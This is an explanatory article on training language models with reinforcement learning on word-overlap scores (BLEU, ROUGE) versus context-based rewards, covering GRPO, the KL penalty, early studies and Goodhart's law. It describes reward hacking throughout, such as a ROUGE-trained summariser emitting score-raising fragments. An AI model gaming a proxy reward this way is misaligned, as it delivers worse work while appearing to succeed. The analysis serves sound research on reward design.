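# Reinforcement learning on context-based answer quality, and the risk of optimising an overlap metric

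## What are overlap scores and context-based rewards, and how does reinforcement learning use them?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a distribution over answers, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes this distribution by sampling answers to a prompt, scoring each one with a program or a second model, and updating the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and it is the only information about an answer's quality that the update uses.

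In many tasks, the answer should be based on a text that comes with the prompt, called the context, such as a news article to summarise, a contract to answer questions about, or passages that a search engine has returned. Developers have two broad ways of scoring such answers. An overlap metric counts the words or word sequences that the answer shares with a reference, an example answer that a person or another model wrote beforehand. A context-based reward measures whether the context supports the answer and whether the answer responds to the question, regardless of how any reference is worded.

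Both scores are proxy rewards, measurable numbers used in training in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy but leaves the quality unchanged or worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) warned early, in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, that a system can raise its overlap score without its output becoming more readable or relevant. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, despite its name, as the arithmetic at the end of this section shows.

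### Counting shared words

In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a quick substitute for human evaluation of machine translation, which could take weeks or months. Their unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, and their starting point is precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. Plain precision has an obvious hole. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of the word "the" seven times scores 7/7. BLEU closes the hole by clipping. Each n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, and since "the" occurs twice there, the candidate drops to 2/7. For a single candidate,

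$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in one reference}\big)}{\text{number of n-grams in candidate}}$$

where $g$ runs over the candidate's distinct n-grams. Over a whole test set, BLEU adds up the numerators and denominators before dividing.

Precision also favours very short output. The two-word candidate "of the" has perfect one-word and two-word precision against references of sixteen words and more. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length $c$ and the length $r$ of the closest reference:

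$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

For "of the", with $c=2$ and $r=16$, the penalty is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.001. The exponential term is a geometric mean, so a single $p_n$ of zero makes the whole score zero.

ROUGE followed two years later, for summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, turned the fraction round and measured recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate recovers:

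$$\text{ROUGE-}N=\frac{\text{n-grams the candidate shares with the reference}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L drops the fixed n and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. With a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $n$ words,

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m},\quad P=\frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n},\quad F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

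Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2, because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L, with $\beta=1$, ranks them correctly at 0.75 and 0.5, but the second candidate still gets half the maximum score despite swapping killer and victim. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Researchers now commonly report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as F1 too, although Lin's original ROUGE-N measured only recall.

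BLEU and ROUGE were both designed to rank systems. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people, and found correlations of 0.99 with judges who knew only English and 0.96 with bilingual ones. Lin likewise correlated each summariser's average ROUGE score with its average human grade. Neither result shows that the score of a single sentence is reliable. Papineni and colleagues noted in a footnote that BLEU only has to agree with people on average over a test set, and that a fluent "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if every reference happens to use "economy of East Asia". Reinforcement learning uses the metric in the way they cautioned against, because the reward has to grade individual answers.

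An overlap metric is attractive as a reward because it takes little compute. It needs only a reference and a few lines of code, whereas a context-based reward needs a second model. This is either a support checker, which estimates whether a passage supports a claim, or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the answer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU itself as the reward for training modern language models, and reports that BLEU scores answers up to 48 times faster than an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The formula also had to be smoothed, because a single answer often shares no four-word sequence with its reference and would otherwise score zero.

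### Faithful, true, or worded like the reference

Suppose the context is "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 2015", the question is when the museum closed, and the reference answer is "The museum closed in 2015". An answer is faithful to the extent that the context supports its claims, true if it gives the date the museum actually closed, and a match for the reference if it uses the same words. An answer can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. If the context has the date wrong and the museum closed in 2016, "It shut for repairs in 2015" is faithful but false, and shares two of its six words with the reference. "The museum closed in 2016" is true but unfaithful, and shares four of its five words with the reference.

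Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for failures of both faithfulness and truth. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, where the output departs from verifiable facts, from faithfulness hallucination, where it contradicts, ignores or adds to the context. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show how easily the two are confused. For example, a model might be given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", then asked where Holmes lives, and reply that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher working on summarisation would probably count that reply as a hallucination, while one working on open questions about the world would not. They propose that every evaluation state which body of facts it treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.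 A reward for faithfulness gives precedence to the context, even when the context is wrong.

A summary can match its reference closely without being faithful to the source article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles against the articles themselves. The reference summaries, written by BBC journalists, were no more faithful than the machine-written ones. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators agreed on at least one word that the article did not support, usually part of a true detail that the journalist knew from elsewhere. A model that copies the style of such references learns to add details but lacks the journalist's knowledge, and over 90% of the additions made by the best model tested were wrong. ROUGE scores correlated only weakly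 with the faithfulness judgements. The rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20, against 0.43 for an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. One system's summary said that an invented "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor of London, yet it scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1.

Those summarisers are long obsolete, and we can infer little about current models from their error rates, but the figures for the reference summaries still hold because people wrote them. Maynez and colleagues also defend additions from background knowledge when these are true and improve the summary, as when a sports report explains what a result means. A reward based only on support from the context would penalise such additions along with the false ones.

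### Training on a score that has no gradient

Ordinary supervised training raises the probability of the reference summary, word by word. Paulus and colleagues give two reasons why this may not produce a high ROUGE score. First, the model always sees the correct preceding words during training, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Second, a document has many good summaries, but supervised training uses only one as the target. These problems are the motivation for training on the score directly.

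The obstacle is that a neural network learns by gradients: for every parameter, the training program computes how a small change would alter the objective. The ROUGE score of a finished sentence does not depend on the parameters at all. Nudge them, and the same sentence has the same score. Lemberger (2020), in *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization*, sets out the way round this. The parameters do determine how probable each sentence is, so the average score over everything the policy might write changes smoothly with them. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The average is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is itself an average:

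$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy-gradient formula. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from anything that returns a number, such as a word counter, a classifier or a person. The training program estimates the average by sampling one or more answers and scoring them. It then moves the parameters in the direction that makes each answer more probable, by an amount proportional to $R(y)-b$.

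The baseline $b$ is a score subtracted from each answer's reward, so that answers scoring above it become more probable and answers scoring below it become less probable. Without a baseline, training is noisy, because every sampled answer with a positive reward becomes more probable and the useful signal lies in small differences between these increases. Subtracting a constant does not change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to one and the mean of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is therefore zero. Paulus and colleagues used a baseline equal to the score of the policy's default output, produced by choosing the most likely word at each step.

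### GRPO and the KL penalty

Current training often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The usual method before it, PPO, trained a second network of about the policy's size just to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

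$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage takes the place of $R(y)-b$ and applies to every token of the answer. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

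Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 based on a single batch.

Subtracting the group mean is as harmless as subtracting any other baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or 0.9. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. One unusual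 reward therefore shifts the advantage of every other answer.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) derives a closed form for the advantages when rewards are 0 or 1. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, a passing answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failing one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore dominate the update. When every answer passes or every answer fails, the rewards don't differ and the prompt contributes nothing, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes variants of the algorithm that drop the divisions by standard deviation and by length.

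The last term of the objective is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (This "reference model" has nothing to do with the reference answer.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as

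$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. If training has doubled a token's probability, the estimate is about 0.19, and with the paper's coefficient $\lambda=0.04$ the charge is under 0.01. *DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard guard against overoptimisation, that is, training past the point at which further gains in the proxy reduce true quality. The penalty measures distance only, and it charges the same for a move towards better answers as for an equal move towards worse ones.

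The penalty is also optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, as does *Reasoning Curriculum*, to encourage exploration. Both train on mathematics and reward a correct final result, which is a much closer proxy for the goal than word overlap. Their example is therefore weak support for leaving the penalty out when the reward is ROUGE.

### One question, three answers

In the museum example, now with a correct passage, the policy samples three answers to the question of when the museum closed, and training uses GRPO with ROUGE-1 F1 as the reward. For a single reference, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. Answer A has five words and shares four with the five-word reference, so it scores 8/10. Answer B scores 4/11 and answer C scores 10/12. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.21.

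| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 | Advantage | Support reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The museum closed in 1998" | no | 0.80 | +0.63 | 0 | −1.41 |
| B: "It shut for repairs in 2015" | yes | 0.36 | −1.41 | 1 | +0.71 |
| C: "The museum closed for repairs in 2015" | yes | 0.83 | +0.78 | 1 | +0.71 |

Under the overlap reward, the update makes the wrong answer more probable and a right one less probable, and B receives nearly the largest penalty possible in a group of three. A reward that gives 1 for support from the context and 0 otherwise reverses both changes in probability. ROUGE-1 counts the date as one word among five, with the same weight as "the", though the question asked only for the date.

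The wrong answer, A, has a positive advantage because B's score is low. In a group of just A and C, A's advantage would be −1. But the group doesn't have to be especially unlucky for A to be reinforced. If a fourth answer repeated the reference word for word and scored 1.0, A's advantage would still be +0.22.

Longer n-grams make the problem worse. On ROUGE-2 F1, the wrong answer, A, scores 0.75, while the correct answers, B and C, score 0.22 and 0.60. BLEU without smoothing gives A 0.67 and gives B and C zero, because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. The resulting advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, which are the support reward's advantages with the signs reversed. Smoothing by adding one to every count raises B and C to 0.29 and 0.41, but A still scores highest at 0.76.

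The overlap metrics all give the reference answer the highest possible score, 1.0, so a policy that always reproduced the reference would always be right. The problem is how they rank answers that don't match the reference exactly, which make up most of a policy's samples when it is unsure of a date or words things differently.

A reward for support alone would give 1 to "The museum opened in 1998", which the passage fully supports but which does not answer the question. Context-based rewards therefore also score whether the answer responds to the question. The column of 0, 1, 1 also depends on the checker making no mistakes. A checker that accepted answer A because "closed" and "1998" both occur in the passage would return 1, 1, 1. All three advantages would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

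## What happened when earlier models were trained on overlap scores?

In 2015, text generators were usually recurrent neural networks, a forerunner of today's transformers. Researchers trained them one word at a time on human-written references, then evaluated whole generated texts with BLEU or ROUGE. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) criticised this approach for two reasons. The first, which the paper called exposure bias, was that the model learns to continue human-written text but in use has to continue its own. The second was that the training objective and the evaluation metric measured different things.

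An existing remedy, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes fed the model its own words during training but kept the reference words as targets. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", so the next target is "walk" again. Scoring the finished text avoids this problem because it doesn't require a specific word at each position.

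### MIXER and self-critical training

Ranzato and colleagues never got policy-gradient training from a random start to converge in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, even a ten-word headline has some $10^{40}$ possible wordings, nearly all of them worthless. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model that has already had ordinary supervised training and applies reinforcement learning to the last few words of a sentence, then gradually extends it towards the beginning. For a 15-word headline, the model might first train on the reference for words 1 to 12 and on the reward for words 13 to 15. The reward then covers the last six words, then the last nine, until it covers the whole headline.

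Ranzato and colleagues trained models on overlap scores, and the scores rose on all three tasks they tried. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 with supervised training to 16.22, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. But part of the headline gain was specific to the metric used in training. When scored on BLEU, the ROUGE-trained headline model got 5.80, well below the supervised model's 8.16, while a model trained on BLEU got 9.32. They took this as proof that a model should be trained on whatever metric the test uses. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that a higher score on either metric meant better headlines, and they offered no human ratings to resolve the question. One of their sample headlines also misstated its article. The article's first sentence was a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not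 take radical measures, but the headline generated by their method, MIXER, was that Greece "does not take radical measures".

A year later, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM (2016) simplified the method in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. They dropped MIXER's gradual schedule and the extra regression it used to estimate its baseline. Their baseline is the score of the model's own default caption, which requires one extra pass through the network and ties training directly to the output that users will see. Paulus and colleagues soon adopted the same kind of baseline for summaries.

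The IBM team trained mostly on CIDEr, a metric that counts the n-grams a caption shares with several reference captions and gives more weight to informative n-grams. Their best system raised the top CIDEr score on the public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) describes the method as the new standard for training caption models and says it has spread to summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition.

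In a small experiment in the IBM paper, Rennie and colleagues trained one captioning model separately on each of four overlap metrics. The fourth, METEOR, matches single words and also accepts stems and synonyms. The top row of the table gives the model's scores after supervised training, and the rows below give the changes from those scores.

| Trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
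| Reference captions (supervised) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric gains most in the row where it served as the reward. METEOR is the most extreme case, since training on it raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4 points, and also lowered BLEU and ROUGE-L. CIDEr looks like a much better reward, because training on it raised all four metrics. This is only mildly reassuring, since all four compare the caption with the same human references and none uses the image.

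Some captions did get better. For a photograph of a boat in an odd place beside a building, the supervised version of one of IBM's stronger models wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After training on CIDEr, it correctly wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". A weaker model wrongly described parked bikes before the training and "a statue of a man on a bike" after it, yet its typical probability per word rose from about 0.37 to 0.69. Training had increased the model's confidence whether or not it could recognise the boat, which became important in a later dispute.

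### Google asks human raters

Google had meanwhile tried the idea on a far larger translation system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Google trained the model first on reference translations, then refined it with a reward. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, the reward was a related metric called GLEU, which counts all matching runs of one to four tokens, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The baseline was the mean score of 15 sampled translations, much like the group mean in GRPO, and the objective kept a small supervised term to stabilise training.

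On English–French, refinement raised the average BLEU of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the development set but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. Part of the French gain could also be achieved without refinement, by adjusting the search procedure Google used to pick a translation. Two of its settings discourage output that is too short or skips part of the source. With these switched off, the refined model led by 1.7 BLEU points on the development set, but with both models at their best settings it led by 0.8. This suggests that the reward had partly taught the model to translate the whole sentence.

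Google then had people rate the translations, which Ranzato and Rennie's teams had not reported doing. Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 English–French examples from 0 to 6. They saw translations from an older phrase-based system, eight combined neural models before and after refinement, and human translators. Refinement had raised the combined models' BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' score for them went from 4.46 to 4.44.

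The Google paper offers three explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was perhaps too small for raters to notice, or BLEU does not measure what raters care about. In the same test, moving from the phrase-based system to the unrefined neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 on the human scale. At that ratio, the further 0.81 BLEU points from refinement should have raised the human score by about 0.14, but it did not rise. This comparison is crude, since a BLEU point need not mean the same thing between two kinds of system as within one, and it doesn't show that refinement did any harm. Google still found the result doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

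### Paulus and colleagues, and the mixed loss

Raters had no preference when translation models were trained on the reward, but in summarisation it made the text visibly worse. Paulus and colleagues worked on CNN and Daily Mail articles averaging 632 tokens, with reference summaries averaging 53. They trained their network on the references alone, on a ROUGE-L reward alone with the self-critical baseline, and on a mixture of the two. For 100 randomly chosen test articles, five crowd workers graded each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article), without knowing which model had produced it.

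| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Human raters gave the model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores the worst marks on both questions. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it reports the score of 41.16 and then says that human raters found "our model" better, without the two results coming from the same model. The model trained on the reward alone scored 41.16, and the mixed one received the good ratings.

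The reward-only model's summary of a Formula One report starts sensibly and then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and a few stray words. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. Paulus and colleagues found that the most common readability problem in the reward-only model's output was short, truncated sentences towards the end.

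The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why fragments pay. With equal weight on precision and recall, the score is $F=2L/(m+n)$, where $L$ is the length of the longest common subsequence and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the reference and the summary. Suppose the model adds one more word, which has a probability $q$ of lengthening the common subsequence by one. The expected score becomes $2(L+q)/(m+n+1)$, and this is an improvement whenever

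$$q>\frac{L}{m+n}=\frac{F}{2}$$

At the reward-only model's average ROUGE-L of about 0.39, adding any word with more than roughly a one in five chance of matching raises the expected score. Common words such as "in" and "the" will often have a chance that high, and the formula doesn't measure whether they form a sentence. A metric based purely on recall would be even more permissive, because extra words would never lower the score. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward but gave it up because the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

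Their remedy was the mixed loss, a number that training tries to lower:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma\,\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^s_t)\;-\;(1-\gamma)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t)$$

Here $y^s$ is a sampled summary, $\hat y$ is the model's default output, $y^*$ is the reference, $r$ is the ROUGE-L reward, and each word's probability depends on the article and the words before it. The first term is self-critical training. If the sample earns a higher reward than the default, lowering the loss means making the sample more probable. The second term is ordinary supervised training. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a model that predicts human text well has also learned what readable text looks like, so the second term should keep the first from making summaries less readable. It works somewhat like the KL penalty, but pulls the policy towards the references rather than the starting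 model.

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, but the supervised term has more influence than this suggests because the two terms differ in scale. If a sample beats the default by 0.05 on a ROUGE-L scale of 0 to 1, each of its words enters the loss with a weight of about 0.05, and each word of the reference with a weight of 0.0016, a ratio of about thirty to one. The reward term also changes sign from sample to sample, while the supervised term always favours the reference. This small but consistent influence was enough to raise readability from 4.18 to 7.04. It lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points on CNN/Daily Mail and by only 0.2 on a second dataset of New York Times articles, for which they report no human ratings.

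The mixed model improved only on the two qualities the raters were asked to judge, readability and relevance. In the Formula One example, its summary says that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races concern Nico Rosberg and Lewis Hamilton, team-mates at Mercedes, and they did not all take place in Bahrain. The sentence is readable and covers a relevant subject, but the article does not support it. The raters were not asked about such errors, and neither ROUGE-L nor the supervised term measures whether the article supports the summary.

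### Did the reward do any of the work?

All these results assume that the model had learned from its reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They refined a German–English translation model with a BLEU-based reward, and its score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every sample, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

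Training with a constant reward can make a model's most probable tokens even more probable, although in theory it should teach the model nothing because the average update is zero. A model computes a token's probability $p$ from a raw score. One training step with a constant reward raises that score in proportion to $1-p$ if the model samples the token, and lowers it in proportion to $p$ if the model samples another. For a token with $p=0.9$, nine steps in ten give an update of $+0.1$ and one in ten gives an update of $-0.9$, so the updates cancel out in the long run. However, a translation model rarely sees the same half-finished sentence more than a handful of times, so in most places it gets the small increase and never the large decrease. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting sharpening the peakiness effect. They point to earlier work in which sharpening a model's distribution without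 any reward had improved its text about as much as an elaborate training method.

They also doubted that a reward could teach a model to use words that were not already likely. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the right token was not already ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

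If that were the full explanation, it would matter little whether the reward was BLEU or something better. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued that the test gave the reward little opportunity to make a difference, because Choshen and colleagues had refined a model on the same kind of data it had already learned from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested that case with translated TED talks, and also a harder one in which a model trained on a different collection had to adapt to the talks. For most of their models, they used a baseline or rescaled the rewards so that a poor sample could become less probable. They also varied how readily the model sampled less likely translations.

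In the easy case they too found little gain, at most about half a BLEU point. In the hard case, training on BLEU rewards raised the score from 20.35 to 24.86 with ordinary policy gradients and to 27.08 with minimum risk training, a related method that compares five samples for each sentence. Supervised training on the new references reached 29.38. Minimum risk training therefore achieved about three quarters of the supervised gain, although the model never saw the references and received only a score. A constant reward made translations worse at the usual learning rate and raised the score by only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate.

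Peakiness does not explain the difference, because the constant reward sharpened the adapted model's distribution more than any of the informative rewards did, yet brought no improvement. The IBM caption table also supports this. Rennie and colleagues started all four runs from the same model, and training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 15 points, while training on METEOR lowered it by 10. An effect that does not depend on the reward could not have done both. Choshen and colleagues were most likely right about refinement on familiar data, where the gains were small and partly an artefact, but their result does not seem to hold in general. The jump in confidence on IBM's wrongly described boat looks like an effect of peakiness, although Rennie and colleagues ran no constant-reward control that could confirm it.

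Both sides of this dispute measured their results with BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a model can learn what BLEU rewards, but left open whether readers would prefer its output. Their finding makes the choice of reward more important, because a reward that changes what a model writes can also make the writing worse, as ROUGE-L did with the Formula One summary.

### ROUGE against human judgement, and the first replacements

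OpenAI produced the clearest measurement of how well ROUGE tracks summary quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, then used it as the reward for training language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The comparisons also let them check how often labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score.

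On pairs of samples from supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time. On samples from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. A plausible cause is that the model's summaries had become better than the references. Labellers preferred the output of the smaller feedback-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written reference 61% of the time. Resemblance to a reference is some evidence of quality at first, but it becomes little or none once the model's summaries are better than the references.

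The reference summaries used in news summarisation were also a weak standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article to its reference summary. In the earlier paper by Paulus and colleagues, using the first three sentences as the summary scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than their supervised network's 38.3.

Stiennon and colleagues then optimised for ROUGE without reinforcement learning. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means harder optimisation, but the model itself doesn't change. The share of selected summaries that people preferred to the reference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when the program used ROUGE than when it used a learned reward. Because this method involves no training, unstable training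 can't explain the result, and the fault must lie in the score. The learned rewards also had limits, and hard training against an early version led to overoptimisation.

Unlike ROUGE, a reward model of this kind takes the post as input. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. ROUGE-L still gives a score of 0.5 to a sentence in which the gunman kills the police when the police kill the gunman in the reference.

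In 2019, two groups built reward functions that used the source document. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained one on human ratings of about 2,500 CNN/Daily Mail summaries. It takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues, who built on this work, report that people preferred summaries from a model trained with this reward to those from a model trained on ROUGE.

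The basic score in *Answers Unite!* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) needed no human ratings as training data. Names and other entities in the article's sentences were blanked out to make questions, and a question-answering model tried to fill the blanks using only the summary. The reward rose with the number of blanks it filled correctly and its confidence in those answers. Models trained on such scores did better than ROUGE-trained ones, both with human judges and on automatic metrics. A summary could now earn credit for a fact that the reference left out, in words that the reference didn't use. But the questions covered only what was in the article, so a summary that answered them all and then added an invented claim would not lose any reward.

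## Why can a score keep rising after quality has stopped?

When Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone, the score rose but quality fell. The same happened when Stiennon and colleagues picked the highest-ROUGE summary from ever larger batches. The economist Charles Goodhart had described the general pattern decades earlier, in work on British monetary policy. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert quotes Goodhart's warning that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

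Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model scores well on new examples too, but the measure is wrong. Computing ROUGE on held-out articles therefore can't detect the problem.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure can fail in different ways. It can contain noise, in which case part of every gain in score is luck and quality rises more slowly than the score. Its correlation with quality can also break down once optimisation reaches unusual texts, and quality can then fall.

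### Selecting on noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from a proxy score $\hat X$ that equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of a text with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

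The fraction at the end is quality's share of the variation in scores. If it is one half, a text that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in quality, and luck accounts for the other five.

Quality might account for about 5% of the variation in ROUGE scores. This estimate is an illustration, because it assumes that scores and quality are jointly normal, which nobody has shown. Under that assumption, if the correlation between score and quality is $\rho$, quality accounts for $\rho^2$ of the variation in scores, and the better of two random summaries has the higher score with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. ROUGE scores matched the preferences of Stiennon's labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, which gives $\rho=\sin(0.07\pi)\approx0.22$ and $\rho^2\approx0.05$.

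Now let a program pick the highest-scoring of $N$ samples. The table gives the average result in standard deviations above an ordinary sample.

| Samples | Score of the chosen one | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 |

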